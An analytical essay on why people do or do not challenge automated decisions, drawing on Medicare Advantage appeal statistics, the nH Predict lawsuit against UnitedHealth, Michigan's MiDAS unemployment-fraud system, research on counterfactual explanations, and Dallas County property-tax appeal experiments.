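### What the unappealed denials could hide

Patients or their doctors appealed, on average, 115 of every 1,000 Medicare Advantage denials in 2024. Insurers reversed about 93 of those 115 denials and upheld the other 22.

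If every denial had gone to appeal, how many would the insurers have reversed? At one extreme, none of the 885 would have succeeded, and the total would have stayed at 93, or 9.3%. At the other, all 885 would have succeeded, for a total of 978, or 97.8%. The figures alone rule out nothing in between. In general, if a is the appeal rate and r is the reversal rate, the share of all denials that a full set of appeals would reverse lies between

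a × r and a × r + (1 − a)

The gap between the two limits is 1 − a, the share of denials that nobody appealed. Changing the reversal rate moves both limits by the same amount, so it doesn't narrow the gap. Even at CVS Health, which had the highest appeal rate, the gap is 80 percentage points. At Kaiser, the range is from 0.8% to 99.2%.

Neither extreme is plausible. If insurers would have reversed 10% of the unappealed denials, the overall share would be 18%, and at 40% it would be 45%. It would reach 80.7% only if the unappealed denials were as weak as the appealed ones. People who apply the reversal rate to all denials assume this, usually without saying so.

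### Strong cases and well-supported patients

People are more likely to appeal when they expect to win and when appealing is easy for them. The first tendency leads more people with strong cases to appeal. Because of the second, more appeals come from people who have help, such as a patient whose hospital employs someone to write appeals, and their cases may be no stronger than anyone else's. Either tendency could produce the same published figures. An example with two imaginary insurers, whose reviewers are assumed always to reach the right answer, shows this.

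| | Insurer A | Insurer B |
|---|---|---|
| Denials | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong denials | 100 | 800 |
| Wrong denials appealed and reversed | 93 | 93 |
| Correct denials appealed and upheld | 22 | 22 |
| Appeal rate | 11.5% | 11.5% |
| Reversal rate | 81% | 81% |
| Wrong denials left standing | 7 | 707 |

Insurer A's patients are very good at recognising mistakes and appeal 93% of the wrong denials. Insurer B's patients appeal about one denial in nine, whether right or wrong, perhaps because only one patient in nine has a doctor with time to help. A regulator who saw only the two rates could not tell the insurers apart, although Insurer B has left a hundred times as many mistakes uncorrected.

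Government-run traditional Medicare offers a clue about which pattern is more realistic. It requires advance approval for only a few services, and KFF's January analysis gives appeal figures for each group of them in fiscal year 2022. The last column multiplies the two rates.

| Service | Appeal rate | Reversal rate | Reversals per 1,000 denials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-emergency ambulance transport | 19.6% | 26.3% | 52 |
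| Certain hospital outpatient services | 6.6% | 22.2% | 15 |
| Certain medical equipment and prosthetics | 1.5% | 63.9% | 10 |

Equipment had by far the lowest appeal rate and the highest reversal rate, as one would expect if only people with very strong cases appealed. Ambulance denials had a much lower reversal rate but led to five times as many reversals per 1,000 denials as equipment did. Ranking the services by reversal rate alone would therefore make equipment look worst, even though ambulances had the most reversals per denial. Kaiser's results also fit poorly with the idea that few appeals mean strong appeals, since its appeal and reversal rates were both the lowest among Medicare Advantage insurers.

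The share of Medicare Advantage denials that were appealed rose from 7.5% in 2019 to 11.5% in 2024, yet insurers reversed more than 80% of appealed denials every year. If the earlier appeals had already included nearly all the strong cases, the additional ones should have been weaker and the reversal rate should have dropped sharply. It did not, which suggests that many winnable cases went unappealed in 2019 and that many may still. This inference is tentative because insurers may also have changed what they denied.

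It would help to know who appeals. A federal rule would have required Medicare Advantage insurers to study how prior authorization affects people with certain social risk factors, beginning in 2025, but the Trump administration announced in June 2025 that it would not enforce the requirement. Surveys that ask people why they did not appeal can fill some of this gap.

### What a reversal means

A denial can be reasonable even if it is later reversed. KFF points out that the original request may have lacked the documents needed to justify the care. Suppose a surgeon's office requests a scan but forgets to attach the examination notes. The insurer refuses, then approves the scan after the office appeals and includes the notes. The insurer may have been right to refuse on the evidence it had, but the patient needed the scan all along and has waited longer for it.

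Whether to call this an error depends on the purpose of the count. Someone testing the insurer's software would ask whether it handled the file correctly, while someone concerned about patients would count the delay, whoever caused it, and ask why the notes were missing. The surgeon's office may have been careless, but the insurer's instructions may also have been unclear. An insurer with many reversals of this kind could probably prevent more harm by calling surgeons' offices than by improving its model.

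The 80.7% figure also includes cases in which the insurer approved only part of what it had refused, so a patient who wins two of four missing therapy sessions counts as a success. Insurers may also reverse some denials to avoid the cost of continuing to argue. Ken Drost's insurer rejected two appeals, then agreed to pay just before the third hearing, although nothing about his hip had changed.

Reviewers also uphold denials that they should reverse. Dolores Millam lost twice before a judge ruled that her insurer should pay. If the count had stopped at the first appeal, her case would have counted as evidence that the denial was correct. The range of 9.3% to 97.8% therefore describes how many denials insurers would reverse, which may differ from how many were wrong.

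### The nH Predict lawsuit

naviHealth's nH Predict tool estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. In a class action against UnitedHealth Group, in which Carol Clemens is a plaintiff, the *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that UnitedHealth used the tool in place of doctors while knowing that it had a "90% error rate". News reports and social media posts have widely repeated this figure, which is a reversal rate.

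The complaint bases this number on appeals. It alleges "upon information and belief" that insurers or judges reversed more than 90% of patient claim denials, which means that the plaintiffs believe this but do not claim to know it first-hand. Nobody had tested the tool's predictions against what a random group of patients needed. The complaint also says that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. Its source is a KFF report on 2021 claims under Marketplace plans, which are a different type of insurance and cover mostly younger people. The 2024 appeal rate in Medicare Advantage was more than fifty times as high.

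Even if both numbers were right, they would be weak evidence of the tool's accuracy. An appeal rate of 0.2% and a reversal rate of 90% would mean fewer than two reversals per 1,000 denials. If every denial were appealed, the share reversed could be anywhere from about 0.2% to almost 100%.

The plaintiffs' stories show what the counts leave out. According to the complaint, Darlene Buckner needed rehabilitation after open-heart surgery in November 2023, and UnitedHealth refused to approve it. A hospital case worker appealed for her and won the next day, which would count as a quick success in a table of appeals. But Buckner had already gone home and needed a new referral. She entered the nursing facility four days after winning and returned to hospital about a week later with complications.

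Glennette Kell, who had a badly injured leg, also won an appeal. But the complaint says that UnitedHealth sent her a second denial the day before that ruling and a third soon afterwards. She lost her next two appeals and paid about $10,000 herself. After another operation in November, her doctor again referred her to a nursing facility. Kell expected more refusals, so she went home without asking for the stay, which left no denial or appeal to count.

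The plaintiffs allege that such repeated denials were deliberate and that UnitedHealth usually gave up or paid when a case reached a judge, which kept cases from reaching the final stage of appeal. If so, some of its reversals would reflect legal tactics as well as mistakes.

UnitedHealth denies all this. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in September, the company says the allegation about 90% of denials appears to concern data from the whole Medicare Advantage market. A spokesperson for Optum, the UnitedHealth business that includes naviHealth, told Becker's that qualified physicians decide what is medically necessary and that nH Predict is a tool that helps guide recovery planning (*Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*).

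No court has yet decided who is right. In February 2025, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota held in its *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) that federal Medicare law overrode most of the plaintiffs' seven claims. It allowed two to proceed, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith that comes with a contract. Both depend on what UnitedHealth promised its members, including a statement that its clinical staff and physicians make the decisions.

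People must normally finish the whole Medicare appeals process before they sue. None of the plaintiffs had, but the court excused them, partly because the alleged cycle of new denials and late payments would make finishing almost impossible. At that stage the court had to assume that the plaintiffs' allegations were true, and it has not found that UnitedHealth did these things.

Becker's reports that in March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to give the plaintiffs its documents analysing or discussing nH Predict, and the names of the medical directors and care coordinators involved in denials for 300 members. The judge refused to make the company disclose the source code. The order cited a 2024 Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. That finding is stronger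 evidence of a change than the 90% figure, but it does not establish how many of the additional denials were wrong.

UnitedHealth noted in its September answer that the court had not certified the case as a class action, so the case could not yet proceed on behalf of other members. *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) had given the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to request certification and set an approximate trial-ready date of 6 December 2027. Both dates could slip, because at a hearing on 1 September Judge Elkins gave the plaintiffs' experts another month and told the parties to propose extensions to other deadlines (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Scheduling Order*, 2026). By then Clemens and two other plaintiffs, Frank Perry and William Hull, had died, and their estates had taken over their claims.

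Other insurers besides UnitedHealth face such cases. Potter describes a similar class action against Humana, which also used nH Predict, and a suit over Cigna's PxDx system, which allegedly let doctors deny claims in batches at about one a second.

### Platform appeals and direct checks for error

Online platforms could supply more direct evidence of how often people contest automated decisions, because their software often removes posts or restricts accounts before a person reviews them. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms of every size to give users reasons for such decisions and to say whether they used automation. Its complaint rules generally exempt small companies, but larger platforms must give users at least six months to complain, free of charge, and may not rely on automation alone to decide the complaints. They must also publish how many complaints they received and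 how many decisions they reversed.

These counts are direct evidence where software made the original decision, but the Act's reporting article does not itself require platforms to count complaints about automated decisions separately. The appeal rates would also be a poor guide to what patients or borrowers do. Complaining about a deleted post may take a minute on the same screen, while the Millam family's appeal took months and about 100 phone calls. Most people can live without a deleted post. Users who earn a living from their accounts have far more reason to complain, so the complaints platforms receive will not represent all their mistakes.

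The Act requires platforms to publish indicators of their automated tools' accuracy and possible error rate as well as complaint figures, and rightly treats these as different measures. Few people will appeal if a system makes few mistakes, or if they do not understand the notice, cannot find the records or are too ill to fight. A company could therefore lower its appeal rate by improving its decisions or by making the appeal form longer. A high reversal rate shows that appealed decisions were often changed, but it is weak evidence about decisions that nobody appealed. Both rates miss nearly all mistakes in a person's favour, because almost nobody appeals against an approval.

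A better test, which would not require patients to file anything, would be to review a random sample of the decisions that nobody contested. Suppose independent doctors re-examined 400 unappealed Medicare Advantage denials from 2024, using full medical records, and concluded that they would have reversed 160. Combined with the known appeals, and assuming the doctors applied the same standard as the insurers' reviewers, this would put the share of all denials open to reversal at about 45%, with a margin of error of roughly four percentage points. The possible range would shrink from 88.5 percentage points to about nine.

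## Learning costs and what a notice must tell people

Many people never challenge a wrong decision because they do not learn enough to object. Anyone who contests an AI decision must find out five things, and different obstacles block each one.

| What the person must learn | What can get in the way |
|---|---|
| That an organisation has made a decision | The notice goes to an address or online account the person no longer uses |
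| That an automated system took part | The organisation decides that its tool had too little influence to mention |
| That they can challenge the decision | The letter sounds final, or the right to appeal is in the small print |
| On what grounds | The letter gives no reason, or one that the person cannot check |
| What a win would be worth | The gain depends on rules the person does not know |

People can appeal a decision without knowing that software took part in it. Some nursing home patients appeal first, and their lawyers find the algorithm's report afterwards. But a patient who believes a doctor assessed her will dispute the doctor's judgement, even though the mistake may be a wrong entry in the software's data.

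### Michigan's automated fraud findings

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used software called the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to identify fraud and set penalties. When MiDAS found a discrepancy in someone's records, it sent them a multiple-choice questionnaire that included a question about whether they had deliberately given false information to get benefits. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, the notice did not explain why the agency suspected fraud.

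The questionnaires went to claimants' online accounts with the agency. MiDAS checked claims up to six years old, so many account holders had long since stopped receiving benefits and had no reason to log in. Sometimes the system never sent the questionnaire. According to the Sixth Circuit federal appeals court's ruling in *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), MiDAS automatically determined that claimants had committed fraud if they answered yes to any question or did not reply within ten days.

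That account rests on the claimants' allegations, but the Sixth Circuit's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023) also describes unreturned questionnaires as leading to fraud findings. Doing nothing produced the adverse decision in Michigan, whereas in most appeal systems it leaves an existing refusal in place.

Teddy Broe, one of the claimants described in the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), collected benefits in 2013. In July 2014 the agency ruled that he had not been eligible and demanded more than $8,000, including penalties and interest. Broe did not protest, because the messages went to an account he no longer used. He wrote to the agency in April 2015, and it took his tax refunds in May. The agency at first rejected his appeal as too late, then reconsidered and ruled in his favour in November.

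Grant Bauserman knew about the accusation and protested on time. The agency told him in December 2014 that he owed $19,910, seized his tax refund in June 2015, and declared its own findings "null and void" that September. Better notice would have helped Broe far more than Bauserman, whose problem was that the agency did not properly consider his protest before it seized his refund.

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency later reviewed roughly 50,000 fraud cases involving about 40,000 people. Its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that the computer alone had decided more than 20,000 of those cases. Michigan Public (2016) reported that the state's own review found 93% of such computer-only findings to be wrong. If that rate applied to all 20,000, the software wrongly accused people of fraud more than 18,600 times.

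This 93% comes from a review of the agency's own files, while the 90% figure in the UnitedHealth lawsuit comes only from appeals. The 93% figure does not cover the other 28,000 or so cases.

Many people did appeal. State auditors found that the backlog of unemployment cases waiting for a judge peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015 (*State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed*, FOX 17, 2016). Judges sided with the agency in only 21% of cases that did not involve fraud. In a second audit, state auditors told the agency to explain better why it was accusing people (*New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings*, FOX 17, 2016).

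The litigation ended with money for claimants but no trial of the agency's leaders. In the federal case, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan refused to let the claimants sue as a class, because MiDAS had affected them in different ways. But it said a class action might suit people whom the system had found guilty solely because they did not return the questionnaire. In June 2023 a divided Sixth Circuit panel sharply criticised the system but held that the agency's leaders should not have to face a jury (Ferguson, 2023, *Mich. Staffers Not Liable For Unemployment Fraud Error*).

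The claimants did better in the state case. In July 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court held that they could seek damages for violations of their constitutional right to due process. That autumn the state paid $20 million to settle, according to Bridge Michigan. The agency had already refunded, or started refunding, more than $16 million by July 2017 (Pluta, 2017). Most of the settlement and refund money came years after the seizures.

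MiDAS used fixed decision rules, so it is direct evidence about AI only if AI is defined broadly. But the failures of notice did not depend on how the software reached its conclusions. A more sophisticated model would have caused the same problems if its notices had been sent to the same dormant accounts.

### Letters that lead people to act

Even people who receive a decision may not know that they can challenge it. The Commonwealth Fund, a health research foundation, surveyed insured working-age Americans for *Unforeseen Health Care Bills and Coverage Denials by Health Insurers in U.S.* (2024). Fewer than half of those who received a bill they believed was wrong challenged it. The most common reason the others gave was that they did not know they had the right. Among people whose insurer refused care that a doctor recommended, more than half said neither they nor the doctor challenged the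 refusal.

The survey provides indirect evidence and relies on people's memories. It suggests a much higher appeal rate than the 11.5% that Medicare Advantage insurers reported for 2024. The two groups differ in age and insurance, and people probably forget small refusals sooner than large ones.

A clearer letter can make a considerable difference. For *Psychological Frictions and the Incomplete Take-Up of Social Benefits*, Bhargava and Manoli (2015) worked with the US tax authority on an experiment involving 35,050 people who appeared to qualify for a tax credit for low-paid workers but had not claimed it after a first notice. The unclaimed credits totaled about $26 million, or roughly $740 per person. The researchers randomly varied the length and layout of a second letter and its worksheet, and whether the letter stated how much the person could receive.

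Simplifying the letter raised the response rate from about 14% to 23%, and stating the possible benefit raised it further. Messages meant to reduce stigma, or to ease worries about the effort and the risk of an audit, did not help. Even a dense letter got a response from some people who had ignored an earlier one, so a single notice is a poor test of whether someone wants to act.

The experiment is evidence only by analogy, because the tax authority was inviting people to claim money it believed they were owed. Replying to a refusal usually requires an argument as well as a worksheet. The experiment therefore gives good reason to shorten refusal letters and state the sum at stake, but no good reason to expect the same nine-point gain.

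### Knowing what a win is worth

Homeowners in Dallas County, Texas, can appeal the home value that the county uses to determine their property tax. Assessors often use statistical models to estimate such values, and the models miss some features of a house.

Holz, Perez-Truglia and Zentner (2025), in *Does Tax Avoidance Trickle Down?*, tested which facts lead homeowners there to appeal. In April 2022 they invited about 100,000 households to take an online survey, and they analysed 3,681 responses. Participants estimated the average savings from an appeal, the share of owners of similar homes who appealed, and the share of the richest 1% who did. For each question, a random half then learned the true answer. The researchers used county records to see who went on to appeal.

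Each additional $100 that people expected to save per year raised their chance of appealing by 1.3 percentage points. In the group that received no information, 45.5% appealed on their own behalf. Learning how many other people appealed had no detectable effect, whether those people were neighbours with similar homes or the very rich. Yet of the 84 experts whom the researchers asked to predict the results, 76% thought that higher appeal rates among similar households would encourage people to appeal.

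Expected savings correspond to p × V in the rule for when a challenge is worthwhile, so the experiment supports the rule's most basic prediction. The effect is modest, however. If it stayed constant, a $1,000 increase in expected savings would raise the appeal rate by only 13 percentage points.

Holz and colleagues promised every participant step-by-step filing instructions, so their result for the savings figure applies to people who can also find out how to appeal. Their participants were unusually keen on appealing, which could exaggerate the figure's effect. It also makes the failure of the other information more convincing, because even these people did not respond to it. The researchers did not separately test telling people how many appeals succeed, so the experiment does not show how well publishing reversal rates would work.

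People can struggle to work out what a successful appeal is worth. Texas limits annual increases in the taxable value of a main home to 10%. If the county taxed a house on $300,000 last year and now values it at $400,000, the limit reduces this year's taxable value to $330,000. An owner who persuades the county to lower its valuation to $350,000 would win the appeal but save nothing this year, because only a valuation below $330,000 would reduce the bill. A notice that gave only the new valuation would encourage some owners to file pointless appeals and leave others unaware that an appeal would be worthwhile.

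### Advice for next time and grounds for objecting now

Laws that require reasons do not always require reasons that help a person object. An explanation can support recourse, by showing people what to change to be approved next time, or contestation, by helping them show that the existing decision was wrong. For example, a lender might tell a refused borrower that she would have got the loan if she had paid off a credit card. This advice can be useful, but if the lender has confused her with someone with the same name, she could spend thousands of dollars following it without correcting the mistake.

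Many systems can generate counterfactual explanations, which state what change in the facts would have changed the result. A typical one is that the lender would have approved an applicant's loan if her income had been $5,000 higher. These explanations are easy to produce and understand. Huang and Grote (2026) argue in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* that the ones chosen for recourse are usually poorly suited to contesting a decision.

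Recourse depends on facts that a person can change, such as savings or work experience, but the strongest grounds for objecting to a decision often involve facts they cannot change, such as race, sex or age. A rejected applicant has a powerful complaint if he learns that the employer would have interviewed him had he been white. A tool designed to give practical advice would leave that explanation out because he cannot change his race.

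An employer has little reason to tell a rejected applicant that race affected the decision. Many counterfactuals, or changes that would have led to a different outcome, can be true of the same rejection, so the employer can truthfully say that another year's experience would have been enough and not mention race. Giving applicants every counterfactual quickly becomes unmanageable. A model might favour white men even if it shows no preference for white applicants or for men overall, so someone checking race and sex has to test each separately and both together. With ten such characteristics, each with two values, there are 1,023 combinations to test.

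Errors in the data raise a simpler problem. Huang and Grote imagine Aisha, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because its records overstate her debt-to-income ratio. A counterfactual that mentioned the required ratio would reveal the mistake, because she could see that she already met the requirement, but one about the size of her deposit would not. Showing Aisha the figures and asking if they were right would be easier and more reliable.

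### Why an odd explanation may not prove an error

*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) makes a more general argument. Suppose a lender approves anyone whose chance of repaying is above a cut-off, τ. Given the true facts about an applicant, x, the lender should approve if

p(x) > τ

where p is the true probability that someone with those facts repays. The lender knows neither exactly, so it approves if

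p̂(x̃) > τ

where p̂ is the model's estimate and x̃ is the information on file. The decision can therefore go wrong because the file is wrong, because the model is wrong, or both. It can also be the right decision on the listed facts and still misjudge the person, who would in fact have repaid.

Suppose a counterfactual explanation shows that the lender refused someone earning $39,900 but would have approved her at $40,000. She objects that $100 cannot matter. If she is right, the lender should treat both incomes the same way, but her objection doesn't show which decision is wrong. The lender could accept her argument and refuse people who earn $40,000 too.

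Other explanation tools have the same limitation. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations) fits a simple model to the system's results for cases similar to the applicant's, to show whether each fact raises or lowers the estimate. It might show that asking for a larger loan improves the chance of approval, which seems absurd. This can indicate that the system's estimates are wrong for some similar cases, but the error could be small. If the cut-off is 80%, the system's estimate is 60% and the true figure is 65%, the refusal was still correct.

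A tool called Anchors looks for a few facts that almost always lead to the same decision in similar cases. If those facts seem a poor reason for refusal, a similar applicant may have been wrongly refused, but not necessarily the one complaining.

The mathematics is sound, but the conclusion matters less at the start of a challenge than at the end. Freiesleben and colleagues ask what would justify overturning a decision, while Huang and Grote ask only what would justify a review, which requires a serious possibility of error. Under the GDPR or Colorado's law, a person does not have to prove a mistake before asking for a review. An absurd explanation might prompt them to ask, but it is inadequate when a reviewer wants to know why the result should change.

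Freiesleben and colleagues also set aside ethical objections. If a counterfactual shows that an employer rejected someone because of her race, she can object without proving that the model misjudged her ability.

### Evidence that could change the result

Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that could justify a reversal. The most practical is proof that the organisation used wrong information, together with a test showing that the correct information would have changed the result. To provide it, people need to see their data and be able to rerun the model with different entries.

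People could also present relevant facts that the model did not use. A student flagged by cheating-detection software could produce handwritten notes and earlier drafts of her essay. The argument for admitting such evidence is that an ideal decision-maker who uses more information will, on average, make no more mistakes than one who uses less. Real reviewers are not ideal, and people naturally submit whatever helps them. But a reviewer can allow for that, and refusing to look at the drafts would be hard to defend.

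The third proposal uses the fact that developers can usually build many equally accurate models from the same data, and these models may disagree about a particular person. Suppose 40 of 100 such models would approve a loan and 60 would refuse it. Either the 40 or the 60 are wrong, so a model picked at random has at least a 40% chance of being wrong about this applicant. In general, the minimum chance of error is the smaller of the two shares.

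That smaller share would be a misleading figure to put in a letter. If 99 of 100 equally good models would approve a loan and the lender happens to use the one that refuses it, the smaller share is 1%. The applicant would appear to have almost no case, when in fact she has a strong one. The lender should instead report how many of the models would have approved her loan. Even if all 100 would have refused it, the refusal could still be wrong, because they could all rely on the same faulty data.

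None of this evidence helps when the rule itself is the problem. The Michigan agency could have explained to Broe that he had not answered within ten days and that the system treated silence as fraud. He could have checked every fact and found no mistake. *Two Means to an End Goal* (Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar concern from interviews with 14 experts, which used a French welfare fraud algorithm as an example. The experts stressed that explanations and appeals do not work if the policy behind the system conflicts with the values they are supposed to protect.

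### A right to test the system

In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) proposes giving people a right to test the system that decided their case. After an adverse decision, a person would have 30 days to request access to a secure copy of the system and could run up to 50 tests on it. The copy would have to be the same version that made the decision, but the organisation would not have to reveal how it works. Stewart's example is Maria, a 58-year-old job applicant who scored 0.42 when the pass mark was 0.60. When she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, the score rises to 0.71. The employer must then justify the difference, though the result would not automatically get her the job.

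Stewart supports the proposal with 168 legal and regulatory cases about algorithmic decisions from 2012 to 2025. Among the cases that had ended, people who obtained evidence about the system succeeded in 101 of 109, while people without it succeeded in 1 of 11. The quality of the organisation's explanation seemed to make no difference. All four cases in which people received a detailed explanation but no other evidence failed.

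These numbers are much weaker evidence than they seem. Stewart acknowledges that lawyers choose strong cases, that courts may grant evidence to the people most likely to win, and that a single researcher classified all the cases. Government agencies and well-funded public interest groups brought 85 of the 109 cases with access. In borderline cases, Stewart counted plaintiffs as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims about the system, so the measure of access partly reflects how strong the case already was. The paper also gives two different totals for finished cases without access, 11 and 13.

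The data are direct evidence about contesting algorithmic decisions, but they cover only people who reached a court or regulator. They cannot show how many rejected job applicants would use a testing page, or whether it would help them win. The case for the right rests mainly on fairness, as Stewart says, and on the fact that Maria could not have discovered the effect of her graduation year from a list of reasons.

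Testing would also give people more to learn. Maria has to suspect age discrimination, realise that a graduation year reveals age, and know what to change. Stewart expects people to manage without a lawyer. Huang and Grote also favour letting people run a limited number of tests, but they are more doubtful and suggest that case workers help people choose which tests to run. Their caution seems justified, since people who have never seen a model's inputs will often not know which ones to change.

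One remedy would be for the organisation to run a standard set of tests before sending anyone a refusal. Stewart estimates that 10 to 15 tests could cover the usual protected characteristics. The refusal could include any worrying results and the data the organisation used, so Maria would not have to think of the tests herself. But the organisation would then control evidence that could be used against it. Stewart warns that companies could program their systems to behave better during tests, as some carmakers did with emissions, and proposes surprise inspections using tests the companies have not seen.

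## Compliance costs of forms, evidence and deadlines

People who know they can challenge a decision and have some idea why it is wrong still have to do the work of challenging it. The amount of work varies greatly, but most of it consists of six tasks.

| Task | What it involves | How people drop out |
|---|---|---|
| Identity check | Proving that the decision concerns the person asking | They lack the right document, or their name or address has changed |
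| Form | Finding it, answering the questions and sending it to the right place | They cannot find it, do not understand a question or leave it half finished |
| Documents | Collecting records, often from a doctor, employer or bank | Someone else charges for the records or sends them late |
| Written argument | Explaining why the decision should change | They know the facts but not which ones count |
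| Hearing | Attending or phoning in, and answering questions | They cannot leave work, or they dread it |
| Further stages | Making the case again to a new reviewer | They run out of money or energy, or miss a new deadline |

Deadlines make all six tasks harder. If a patient has four weeks to appeal but her hospital takes six weeks to send her notes, she has to appeal without her best evidence or not at all. Even if nine in ten people completed each task, only 53% would complete all six.

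Some of the best evidence on compliance costs comes from property tax appeals in Dallas County, Texas, where economists gave randomly chosen homeowners help with an appeal, then checked county records to see who filed.

### How Dallas County values homes

A formula produces most of the valuations that Dallas homeowners dispute. Texas law requires each appraisal district, the local body that values property for tax, to develop a model of how a property's features affect its value, apply the model and review the results (Dallas Central Appraisal District, *2023–2024 Reappraisal Plans*). For houses, Dallas Central Appraisal District's *2025 Mass Appraisal Report* (2025) gives this formula:

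market value = land value + (cost of rebuilding × local factor) − depreciation

The local factor adjusts building costs to reflect recent sale prices. Appraisers calculate it from sales of each type of house in a neighbourhood, then apply it to all the similar houses there.

Suppose a plot is worth $80,000, the house would cost $250,000 to rebuild, the local factor is 1.1 and depreciation is $45,000. The formula gives a value of $310,000. The district's staff usually inspect only the outside of a house and assume the inside is in similar condition. If a flood has ruined the kitchen and the owner can show that depreciation should be $75,000, the value falls to $280,000. At the county's average tax rate of about 2%, the correction would save the owner about $600 a year, before any exemptions or limits.

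Dallas Central Appraisal District has 45 residential appraisers for about 680,000 properties, or roughly 15,000 each. They review the formula's results one neighbourhood at a time, and supervisors approve the final figures. According to the district's *Annual Report* (2025), staff reappraised 238,983 residential properties for the 2025 tax year, 89% of them using photographs and aerial images without a physical inspection.

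The Dallas experiments are therefore closely related but indirect evidence about AI decisions. People approve the valuations, but most of the numbers come from a model that is much simpler than the AI systems lenders and employers use. Homeowners also have better access to evidence, since they can look up what a neighbour's house sold for, while a refused borrower cannot find out whom else the bank approved.

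### Letters with instructions and a ready-made argument

Protesting a home's valuation in Dallas County is free and cannot raise the owner's tax bill. Yet only about 17% of homeowners protested in 2020, and half of those used an agent. In *My Taxes are Too Darn High*, Nathan, Perez-Truglia and Zentner (2020) tested whether the work of protesting deterred homeowners. They studied 78,462 households that had not yet protested. For each, a computer program had found a similar house nearby that had recently sold for 5% to 20% less than the county's valuation of the household's home.

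In May 2020, almost four weeks before the deadline, the researchers posted letters to 50,394 of these households, chosen at random. The basic letter directed owners to a website with step-by-step filing instructions. The fuller letter added an argument for the owner to copy. It showed part of the protest form filled in, with a tick beside "Value is over market value", the other house's sale price as the owner's estimate, and a handwritten note describing that house.

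| | No letter | Instructions | Instructions and argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of households that protested | 8.67% | about 10.5% | about 12.2% |
| Increase, in percentage points | | 1.79 | 3.51 |
| Estimated increase among people who read the letter | | 2.55 | 4.98 |

Nobody recorded who read the letters, so the researchers used postal studies to estimate that 95% of the letters arrived and that recipients opened 74% of those, a reading rate of 70.3%. They then scaled up the measured increases to estimate the effect of reading a letter. The measured increase of 3.51 points is therefore more reliable than the scaled-up 4.98 points, which depends on the assumed reading rate. Both are large compared with the 8.67% who protested without a letter.

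The letters did more than remind people of the deadline. If they had worked only as reminders, the two versions should have had the same effect, and the basic letter should have had little effect on owners who had received an official notice a few days earlier. But the basic letter raised protests by 1.45 points among those owners and by 1.94 among the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some recipients told the researchers that they had wanted to protest for years but had not known how.

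Many owners used the ready-made argument exactly as written. Among online protesters who received no letter, 3.4% gave an estimate almost identical to the one the researchers would have suggested. Among those who received the fuller letter, the share was more than 15 percentage points higher. The argument and the other additions to the fuller letter accounted for about 14% of all protests in that group, close to the share who copied the figure. This is consistent with the argument causing the additional protests, although some people who copied it would have protested anyway.

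The fuller letter also reassured owners that they did not need an agent, that the county might offer a settlement without a hearing, and that missing a hearing carried no penalty. The researchers did not test these statements separately, so some of the letter's additional effect may have come from them.

Even among people who read the fuller letter, an estimated 86% did not protest. The extra protests the letter prompted succeeded about as often as other people's, so they were not just cases that were bound to fail.

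The experiment is better evidence about what makes people file protests than about what helps them correct mistakes. County appraisal officials told Nathan and colleagues that owners often use the process to complain about high taxes, whether or not the valuation is wrong. The data partly support this, since some owners protested valuations that were already below an independent estimate. Someone wrongly refused a loan by an AI system may be angrier than these homeowners and need less encouragement to appeal.

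That person would also find it harder to get a ready-made argument. The researchers could write theirs because house sales are easy to find online. A similar argument for a rejected job applicant would require information about a comparable candidate whom the employer interviewed, which usually only the employer has.

### What the paperwork costs in dollars

Nathan and colleagues also estimated how much money would have had the same effect as the fuller letter. This required estimating how strongly homeowners respond to potential savings. They used the 10% limit on yearly increases in taxable value, since owners whose valuations are above the limit gain less from winning.

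The researchers compared owners just below the limit with owners just above it. For each $10,000 by which a valuation exceeded the limit, a successful protest saved about $209 less and the protest rate was about 4.5 percentage points lower, or 2.14 points per $100 of lost savings. Homes to which the limit did not apply showed no such pattern, which makes it more likely that the difference in savings caused the difference in protest rates.

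The fuller letter raised protests by 4.98 points among people who read it, so its effect in money was

4.98 ÷ 2.14 × $100 ≈ $232

A challenge is worthwhile when p × V > L + C + S. The letter lowered the right-hand side by about as much as a $232 larger saving would have raised the left. That reduction includes learning costs as well as compliance costs, because the letter explained how to file and left recipients less to do.

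Nathan and colleagues call $232 a lower bound on the cost of protesting because, even with the letter, owners had to submit the form, keep track of the case and perhaps discuss a settlement or attend a hearing. Those who protested in 2020 saved an average of $338, including those who lost. Effort worth $232 would use up more than two-thirds of that, which could explain why so few people use a free procedure with no financial risk. As a check, the researchers looked at a local firm that handled protests for a flat fee of $139 for homes valued below $200,000 and $305 for those between $200,000 and $500,000.

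Successful protests reduced tax bills by an average of 8.2%. On a $100,000 house taxed at 2%, the saving would be about $165, less than the estimated cost of protesting.

The $232 figure is only a rough estimate, and different assumptions change it considerably.

| Change to the calculation | Estimated value of the letter's help |
|---|---|
| None | $232 |
| Use the measured 3.51-point increase | $164 |
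| Assume owners expected a 75% chance of winning | $174 |
| Assume $100 raises appeals by 1.30 points | $383 |

The third row is needed because the calculation treats the $209 as certain, but an owner above the limit misses out on it only if the protest would have succeeded. The last row uses Holz and colleagues' estimate from their 2022 survey of Dallas homeowners, who were much keener to appeal than most. All the estimates ignore savings in later years. It seems safest to say that a page or two of help was worth about $100 to $400 to the owners it persuaded.

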